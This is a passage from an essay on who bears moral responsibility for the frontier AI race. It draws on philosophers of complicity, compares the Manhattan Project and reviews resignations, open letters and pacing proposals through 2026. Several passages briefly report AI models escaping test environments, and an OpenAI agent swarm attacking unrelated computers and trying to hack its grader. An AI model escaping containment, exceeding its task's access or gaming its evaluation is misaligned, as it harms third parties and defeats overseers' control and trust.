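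Thompson admits that the blame everyone deserves may add up to less than the harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint particular people to find and correct dangerous structures, so that we know whom to blame next time. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because the people who know it best work there. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, yet by Toner's account they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. METR has seen much more of Anthropic's safety work, but only with Anthropic's permission.

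### Joining a shared project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks the main traditions in moral philosophy deal poorly with harms that groups cause. He thinks people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made any difference (discussed in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). If one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", and Kutz thinks the same applies to harm.

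Two of Kutz's examples closely resemble work at an AI lab. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it also uses them to make land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz considers both of them complicit because what they do makes sense only as part of the larger project.

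If a frontier lab's project is wrong, a researcher who joined the lab to work on safety is in much the same position as Miriam. But under Kutz's principle, a forecaster who unintentionally encouraged investors isn't accountable for what the labs did, however much the forecast sped them up, because the forecaster took part in no shared project.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks Miriam can't sincerely separate her work from its purpose, but some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether people's descriptions of their jobs are coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. Someone who studies how models deceive people, and publishes the results, can coherently call that safety work. The same description needs more justification from someone whose training method also makes the company's main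 product sell better.

### Grading an accomplice's blame

We also need a way to judge how much blame each person deserves, and Chiara Lepora, who works for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have proposed one. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017) starts by separating partners from accomplices. Partners commit a wrong together, and each is fully responsible for it. Having seven founders therefore doesn't make each founder of Anthropic only one-seventh responsible for its actions. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong, and someone who contributes nothing isn't complicit.

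*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, lists what makes an accomplice's contribution greater or smaller: how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether the accomplice could reverse it, and whether they helped make the plan. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution. A backup assassin makes a potentially essential one, because the plot needs the backup only if the first shot misses. DeepMind's researchers resemble the backup, because they were already training a large language model when GPT-3 appeared.

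The summary combines these factors in a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is a person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted freely, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of their contribution and *S* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an *R* of 0 and deserves no blame.

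The factors are more useful as a checklist than as a sum, because the formula can give strange answers. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that a company is racing recklessly (*B* = 1) and everyone involved acts freely and knowingly (*R* = 1). An investor who contributes a good deal (*C* = 0.4) but wishes the company would slow down (*S* = 0.1) scores 0.5. A junior engineer who contributes very little (*C* = 0.05) but badly wants to win (*S* = 0.9) scores 0.95. The second half of the formula also leaves out *B*, so enthusiasm counts as much in a petty fraud as in a project that risks everyone's lives.

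Lepora and Goodin were thinking of aid workers who have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They accept that this can be the lesser evil, but insist that it is still an evil, even when done with good intentions. Carlsmith comes close to this position when he says that his employer might play an important part in a catastrophe and that he thinks he should work there anyway.

These ways of dividing blame all assume that somebody is doing wrong. If a careful lab lowers the total danger, its investors and engineers may not be complicit in any wrongdoing.

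### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, discusses harm that results when many people do things that are harmless in themselves. He proposes that everyone who helped to cause such a harm should be fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. A person can escape responsibility by showing that they weren't involved, and in some cases responsibility should depend on how easily each person could have prevented the harm. The aim is to make people careful beforehand, because if everyone knows they will all have to answer for the result, some will call for caution.

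He illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. The traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists in a group fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On one river, boats could moor three abreast but not four. In 1931 the same court held only the fourth boat responsible, since it was much harder for the other three to move.

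OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 were in some ways like the fourth boat. It would have been easier for their founders not to start a company than for Google to abandon its research. Once they had all joined the race, the cyclists became a poor comparison, because one lab does not end the danger by dropping out, as one cyclist does by dropping back.

Floridi recognises that his rule may seem unfair to people who meant no harm, and that it could make everyone too cautious to invent anything. Applied to AI, the rule would also cover a great many people, including the inventors of the transformer and perhaps anyone who has paid for a chatbot. Even if they are all fully responsible, we still have to decide whom to talk to first.

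The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered a similar difficulty in the clothing industry. Factory owners who abuse workers deserve blame, but shoppers, brands and governments also keep sweatshops going by following ordinary rules. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) argues that it is usually wrong to blame those who follow the rules, but that they share a duty to change the system because they take part in it. They can fulfil that duty only by acting together.

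In Young's view, people with more power over the system have more of this duty. According to *Why the social connection model fails*, an article that criticises her theory, she also considers how much people benefit, how strong an interest they have in change and how well they can organise. The staff of frontier labs rank near the top on all four factors, except perhaps interest in change. The 1,171 staff who jointly asked for help in slowing down AI did roughly what Young recommends.

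According to the same article, taking part in a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having this duty. This objection seems fair for AI, because a senator who has never used a chatbot can do more about the race than someone who spent a summer at OpenAI in 2018. Young herself admits that most of us take part in too many unjust systems to work on changing them all.

She makes a good practical point that people who feel accused start looking for someone else to accuse. Altman, whose company Yudkowsky had criticised, publicly credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

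### Whether scientists answer for how others use their work

In *The moral responsibilities of scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have special duties to one another and to science, but that their role doesn't exempt them from the duties everybody has. She disagrees with scientists who say that their job is to find things out and that society decides what to do with the results. Her argument is relevant here because many of the people in this history would call themselves scientists.

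One of those duties is to consider the plausible unintended consequences of one's actions. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Douglas calls it negligent to ignore plausible side effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing. In *The Responsible Scientist*, Forge also holds scientists responsible for consequences they should have anticipated.

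What a scientist could have anticipated depends on the date and the person. Ernest Rutherford's research on radioactivity helped lead to the atomic bomb, but he died before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, as Douglas notes in the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause?* In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but Leo Szilard read about the remark in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

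Hinton and Yudkowsky differed in much the same way. Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Most experts agreed with him for most of his career, so it is hard to call him negligent for his work in the 1980s. That excuse is weaker for the 2010s, when he was working at Google and Bostrom's book was a bestseller.

### Eight roles compared

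The table applies the main factors to a typical safety-minded person in each role, though the academic pioneers mostly raised the alarm after their pioneering work. The last column uses Young's idea that duties depend on power. These are rough judgments, and individuals differ a good deal.

| Role | Contribution | What they knew | Wanted to build frontier AI? | Power to change things now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
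| Founder of a frontier lab | Very large: made the plan and hired the staff | The danger and their own part in it | Yes | The most |
| Capabilities researcher | From tiny to very large | The danger | Usually | Considerable if many act together |
| Safety researcher at a lab | Usually small, but larger if the work improves products | The danger, but perhaps not their effect on it | Partly | Some, through inside knowledge |
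| Early investor | Money that others might have supplied, and a reassuring name | The danger and what the money was for | Partly | Little, except by spending the profits |
| Grantmaker | Money, approval and sometimes a director | The danger and what the money was for | Partly | Some, by funding critics and outside checks |
| Independent forecaster | Indirect and hard to trace | The danger, and that investors might be reading | Usually not | Some, through the press and governments |
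| Academic pioneer | Essential methods, often decades earlier | Little at the time | Wanted clever machines, but had no race in mind | Some, through reputation |
| Writer who inspired founders | Indirect, through other people's choices | The danger, but perhaps not that readers would build it | Usually not | Mostly persuasion |

Founders bear the most blame, whichever theory we use. They are partners rather than accomplices, they acted freely, and they had thought about the danger more than almost anyone. But the three companies differ. DeepMind's founders started in 2010, when there was hardly any race to worsen. OpenAI's founders deliberately added a competitor. Anthropic's founders knew the most about racing when they began, but by 2021 several companies were already training large models, so their decision did less to determine whether the technology would exist.

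Responsibility varies more among capabilities researchers than within any other group. The people who led the work on GPT-3 and published the scaling laws helped make the plan, and they can't take back published results. An engineer who joins a team of thousands in 2026 contributes much less and can still leave. Safety researchers need to consider the effects of their work as well as its label. RLHF, for example, helped turn GPT-3 into a product. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability might lead a company to delay a release.

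Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had similar worries, but only Tallinn stood to profit, which counts in Open Philanthropy's favour. However, Open Philanthropy's grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky held. The seat was supposed to reduce the danger, but since directors help oversee what a company does, it also made him more answerable for OpenAI's actions while he was there.

Someone else's free choice comes between what writers and forecasters do and any resulting harm. Lawyers often treat such a choice as breaking the chain of causation, and we would not normally blame a crime novelist for a murder committed by a reader. This argument protects Bostrom from blame fairly well. It protects Yudkowsky less for introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel, because that gave practical help to people who needed to fund a company. Aschenbrenner's fund also takes him beyond forecasting,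 although nobody has shown how much it sped up AI.

The philosophers would disagree most about these indirect contributors. Kutz's principle doesn't cover a writer who never joined the project. Lepora and Goodin would give the writer a little blame at most, since the writer contributed only distantly and had a different purpose. Floridi would start from full responsibility and ask the writer to show why it should be less. Young wouldn't blame the writer, but might expect them to help change the system.

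Kutz would also disagree with Lepora and Goodin about safety researchers. Kutz thinks a researcher's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the lab would have done the same without them, while Lepora and Goodin think that this matters a great deal, as does the researcher's wish to slow things down. Lepora and Goodin's view seems better for judging an individual, because Kutz's principle gives no reason to judge someone who argued against a reckless release less harshly than someone who argued for it.

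### Whether a warning adds to the blame

Safety-minded people knew more about the danger than most others who worked on AI, which suggests that they deserve more blame for the same actions. A founder who says that AI may kill everyone can't claim to have missed the risk. American criminal law generally treats recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, as worse than negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

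But Douglas calls people reckless if they recognise a danger and do nothing, and many of these people studied how models fail, wrote safety policies and held back some releases. Suppose one driver knows that the brakes are worn and another never had them checked. The one who knows is worse if both drive at full speed, but we should probably prefer that driver if he or she goes slowly and stays off the hills. It is difficult to judge whether the labs have been that cautious, and all three have made their precautions depend on what rivals do.

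Blaming people more for having warned would also give them a reason to keep quiet or to avoid learning about the risks. Thompson's rule against deliberate ignorance deals with part of this problem. An executive who refuses to read the safety team's report is no better than one who reads it and ignores it. The warnings are so well known that no leader of a frontier lab can claim not to know about them. A leader may sincerely think the danger is small, as Yann LeCun does, but then has to show that this view is reasonable and not just convenient.

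A warning can also deserve credit of its own, and how much depends on who heard it and whether they could use it. A factory that warns its neighbours about poisonous smoke doesn't protect them if it keeps producing the smoke and they can't move. Most warnings about AI have been closer to this than to a safety label that a customer can follow, because the public can't avoid the risk. But governments can act on these warnings, and a few have begun to.

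Someone who warned about advanced AI cannot plead ignorance, and the warning reduces their blame only to the extent that it made harm less likely. By that standard, Musk's record is among the weakest, because he announced xAI only months after signing the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Bengio signed the same letter and then spent much of his time on safety and regulation. He has a much better claim to credit, even though his earlier research contributed far more to the technology.

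### Szilard, Rotblat and the atomic bomb

People in AI often compare themselves to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Altman used the name for his own plan in 2015. Two of the physicists are especially relevant because they understood the danger, helped build the bomb anyway and then tried to limit the damage.

Szilard first tried secrecy, assigning his patent on the chain reaction to the British navy to keep it hidden. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible, but a team in Paris published theirs. The next year he persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold a result about the usefulness of graphite in reactors. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which was hard to get. OpenAI's researchers,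 by contrast, published the scaling laws, so every rival could read them.

Szilard also got Einstein to write to Roosevelt, which helped start the American project. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. President Truman apparently never saw it. Many of the other scientists also felt obliged to tell the civilian authorities about the moral implications of their work, according to Green Left's *Oppenheimer, atomic bombings and the ethical responsibility of scientists*.

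Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos, the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. By his own account, he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. He later wrote that most of them stayed out of curiosity, while some wanted to wait until the war was over and a few worried about their careers. The project continued without him, and he spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, sharing the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

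Rotblat had a clear reason for taking part, and he stopped when it no longer applied. Someone who joined a lab because a worse one might win would find it much harder to tell when their reason had stopped applying, since there is always another rival. This is a good argument for deciding in advance what would make one leave, as at least one Anthropic researcher says they did.

The comparison between AI founders and the atomic physicists fails in several ways, most of which make the founders look worse. Science-Education-Research's *How scientists learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* points out that the first atomic weapons were a government project. The physicists could tell themselves that an elected president would decide what to do with the bomb. The founders of AI labs kept that decision for themselves, and many of them became rich. The physicists were also competing with Nazi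 Germany, while OpenAI's rival was Google.

Manhattan Project physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and concluded before the first test that it couldn't. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, said there had never been any such chance. Even if we accept Compton's figure, the low end of Amodei's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times as high.

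The comparison is unfair to the labs in one respect. The physicists were making a weapon, and it killed well over 100,000 people within months. Language models have many peaceful uses, and their makers are trying to prevent the catastrophe they fear.

### Who experts think should act

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports experts' views on who should deal with the dangers of AI from now on. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about. They scored each group's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

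The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and did the same for governments, regulators and standards bodies. People who are only affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Companies that supply chips, data centres and data also scored fairly low, which is surprising given how much chips did to make language models possible.

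These scores are about duties to act, so a high score doesn't mean the experts blamed anybody. But they don't measure duty alone, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to help and causal influence. We therefore can't tell whether the experts gave developers a high score because they cause the danger or because they know how to fix it. The experts may also have been more worried than most, since some nominated themselves. And the study covered seven kinds of participant but not funders, forecasters or writers, the people whose responsibility is hardest to judge.

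The researchers worry that when many groups share responsibility, none of them may accept it. Competition discourages developers from being careful and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups with the highest scores, could fail together.

In a companion study, *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked whether companies at least mention the risks they are supposed to deal with. They searched the public documents, mostly from early 2026, of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought they were especially responsible for it. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination but only two mentioned misalignment.

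The experts had estimated that if companies and governments took no new precautions, there was about a 17% chance that racing between developers would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that risk or the risk that AI would concentrate power in a few hands.

The sample of 100 companies includes Google's parent company but not OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares when Saeri and colleagues chose the companies. Anthropic later warned about concentrated power in its prospectus, and was franker on that point than any of the 100. But Saeri and colleagues count a risk as acknowledged if a company mentions it, even if the company does nothing about it.

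## Resignations, open letters and calls to slow down

In Young's view, people with power over a harmful system have a responsibility to do more than mention its risks. The founders, funders and staff of the frontier labs still have a good deal of power over the AI race. They can leave, quietly or in public. They can also stay and argue, refuse particular work, give away the money they have made, or campaign for rules that bind every company. Enough of them have tried these things for us to compare what they gave up with the results.

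### Leaving, staying and refusing

An engineer who quietly leaves a lab deprives it of some labour, but a rich company can usually hire a replacement, and outsiders learn nothing. An engineer who leaves publicly gives outsiders some information, but may lose friends and later jobs. Someone who stays can see what the lab is about to do and object in time, but also keeps contributing to its work.

Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about how an organisation behaves are often the first to leave. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a reckless release. If 20 of them resign, the objectors fall from 30% of the researchers to 12.5%. But managers also pay more attention to people who might leave. In 2023 about nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned within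 days. Lab employees have not publicly made a threat on that scale to slow AI down.

Refusing particular work has had some success. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and nine engineers declined to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government contracts. Google let the Maven contract lapse and adopted a ban on AI weapons, which it later dropped. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

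### Departures from 2023 to 2024

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, though he said that Google had acted responsibly. He put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He was 75, so he probably gave up little by leaving. His departure made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction, though nobody can trace a particular law to it.

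Yoshua Bengio moved his research towards safety the same year, while keeping his university post in Montreal. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries backed and which first appeared in full in January 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI with no goals of its own, which could judge whether another system's planned action is dangerous. LawZero started with about $30 million, some of it from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, while Anthropic raised roughly 3,600 times as much when it listed.

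OpenAI lost several of its most worried employees in the spring of 2024. Kokotajlo left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing its non-criticism agreement. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the alignment team, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

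After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was superintelligence, so both men continued to develop advanced AI. Of the three departures, Kokotajlo's had the clearest result, because his refusal helped end OpenAI's ban on criticism by departing staff.

Burga (2024) reports in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* that Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of the two companies who published an open letter that June. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still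 worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

California's SB 53 later granted part of what the letter requested. It protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the law, but its requests were narrow enough for legislators to adopt.

### The July 2026 letter

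Two years after four OpenAI employees had signed in secret, 330 of their colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety. A copy of the signatory list made on July 28 has 1,134 entries, slightly fewer than the later total. These include 533 Anthropic employees, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the entries are anonymous. Dario Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed, as did recruiters and salespeople.

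The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. Lichtenberg notes that it followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. The letter asked nothing of the signatories' own employers, and the signatories did not commit to stop work if the government refused.

The chief executive signed the letter, but the company's 533 signers were only about a tenth of the more than 5,000 people Nolan counted there in November. The letter was still useful because when a lobbyist tells a legislator that the danger is imaginary, the legislator can now point out that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI have asked for help in slowing down.

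### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27 and worked on training models to predict text, also signed the letter. Six weeks later, on September 8, he resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not decide by themselves to build such systems. He described Anthropic's staff as trapped by their own reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". That reasoning is close to the company's case for existing, which Coxon had come to see as a reason to leave.

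He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had little to gain from the warning because he had criticised both companies. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

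Coxon is a good witness to how people at the two labs think, but he did not claim to be exposing a particular abuse, and his short stay at Anthropic limits what he could have seen there. His colleagues' responses matter more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

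Hubinger's reply is one of the best arguments for staying. Outsiders had said for years that no lab had a plan, but the person in charge of the work could say it with much more authority. He could also say it without losing his job, which OpenAI's staff could not have counted on in 2024. But because he stayed, people who already wanted to build AI could take him as proof that one can hold these views and keep building it.

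More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Leike's had reached about six million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks Coxon's posts reached more people because senior colleagues confirmed what he said. That probably helped, but the public had also spent the summer reading about models that broke out of tests and into real computer systems. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. As paddo says, this only shows that Coxon had briefed a newspaper in advance, and it has no bearing on what people still employed at Anthropic said.

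Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill, which he had already been working on, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since one of Coxon's posts suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, though he didn't explain who would enforce it. In November Coxon spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where, according to Nolan, the demonstrators wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

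### Amodei's September plan

Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had published an essay the day before, and the heads of three other companies supported it almost at once, which suggests that work on it had begun before Coxon resigned.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

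Anthropic immediately committed to the first of the plan's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the lab. The other two, common rules for labs in democratic countries and coordination with China, depend on governments, since labs may need official support even to agree on speed limits legally. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon agreed with Amodei about the danger but had suggested such a halt.

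Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thought that studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but he also wants the extra time for public deliberation, which legislators could have started in 2023 whatever the models were like.

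### The five principles of November

In November Amodei followed this with five principles for a federal law. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. Under the other two, which concern speed, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

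The waiting period would matter more as AI research speeds up. Even if a model could design its successor overnight, a lab that had to wait 60 to 90 days each time could go through at most four to six generations a year. A lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how the law defines "much stronger".

Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. His position on state law is an improvement on Anthropic's leaked draft bill, and it came after people outside the company objected to the draft.

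He also says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. It has begun working with outside evaluators.

### What other leaders said

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the September call. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the worries "made up", and that President Trump and the Chinese authorities also dismissed them. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, so Huang has as clear an interest in denying the danger as the labs are said to have in advertising it.

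Both governments have done more than those remarks suggest. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It has also backed outside evaluators in its accord on superintelligence. But David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, so they look unlikely to succeed under this administration.

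Safety advocates were divided between liking the proposals and distrusting the strategy behind them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei about state law and liability, and accepts that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks the safety standard Anthropic invites others to copy is "woefully inadequate". If so, Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a faster race, and the precautions it gets in return won't be enough. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

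### What governments and labs have carried out

This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Law in California since January 2026 |
| Outside evaluators inside labs | At work in Anthropic; recommended by the White House, but no US law requires them |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | The White House took steps to set it up in September |
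| Common standards and speed limits for labs in democratic countries | Proposed |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Proposed |
| Federal power to block risky training | Proposed |
| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Sanders promised a bill; Congress has passed nothing |

OpenAI has also brought in evaluators, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls them only "somewhat embedded". Every measure carried out so far helps people find out about dangers, but none obliges a company to slow down. The only slowdowns so far have been voluntary: Anthropic delayed a large training run, according to Zarkesh; OpenAI temporarily paused training its most advanced models; and both companies suspended tests after the summer's escapes.

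### Whether calling for rules is enough

Amodei argues that a careful lab that stopped alone would only let less careful people take the lead. If he is right, the most useful thing such a lab can do may be to campaign for rules that bind everyone. Continuing to build in the meantime would then be no more hypocritical than paying the current tax rate while voting for a higher one.

Critics answer that a promise to slow down if everyone else does costs very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month slowdown would cost a lab $20 billion. If the lab thinks there is a 5% chance that its rivals will agree, its promise costs $1 billion on average. At a 50% chance, it costs $10 billion. So the promise costs least when it is least likely to lead to a slowdown. But a lab can raise or lower that chance by what it says to legislators and competitors, and those statements are better evidence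 of its intentions than the promise is.

The comparison with taxes is also too generous. A single taxpayer can do little to raise the tax rate, whereas four chief executives who between them run most of the leading American labs have already said they favour pacing. If each had really been waiting for the others, they could have begun to negotiate in September. They do face real obstacles, since Chinese labs and Meta were not part of this, there is no agreed way to check compliance, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. But companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, and a lab that was serious about coordination could publish its request.

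A lab can also slow down without stopping altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held something back this year and stayed among the leaders. That counts in their favour, and it also weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Being unable to stop for years doesn't excuse a lab from delaying for weeks or months when it can.

We could judge from a lab's conduct whether its call for rules is sincere or just convenient. A sincere lab would say in advance which rivals have to slow down, by how much, and who decides whether they have. OpenAI's 2018 charter left that last judgment to OpenAI, which kept competing. A sincere lab would also apply the 60-to-90-day wait to its own models before any law required it. Its lobbyists would ask in private for the same bill its chief executive asks for in public, and it would support a stricter bill that had a better chance of passing. A lab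 that wanted the credit without the restrictions would keep its conditions vague and find a new objection whenever a bill or an agreement came close.

Amodei already does fairly well on one of these tests. A speed limit on AI that builds AI would hurt leading labs such as Anthropic most, because others could catch up. The same test is harder for Musk to pass, because his company has been behind and would gain from a rule that held the leaders back.

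Employees can do the equivalent by showing their written conditions for leaving to someone who will remind them. Coxon gave the July letter six weeks. Most of the other signatories are still at work, many for good reasons. But if their conditions for leaving change whenever the lab meets them, a colleague can't tell whether they are staying for a good reason or because it is comfortable.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm might be six to twelve months away, or as early as March 2027. If Congress has passed no legislation by then, Anthropic will have to either slow down without its rivals or keep building during the period he warned about.
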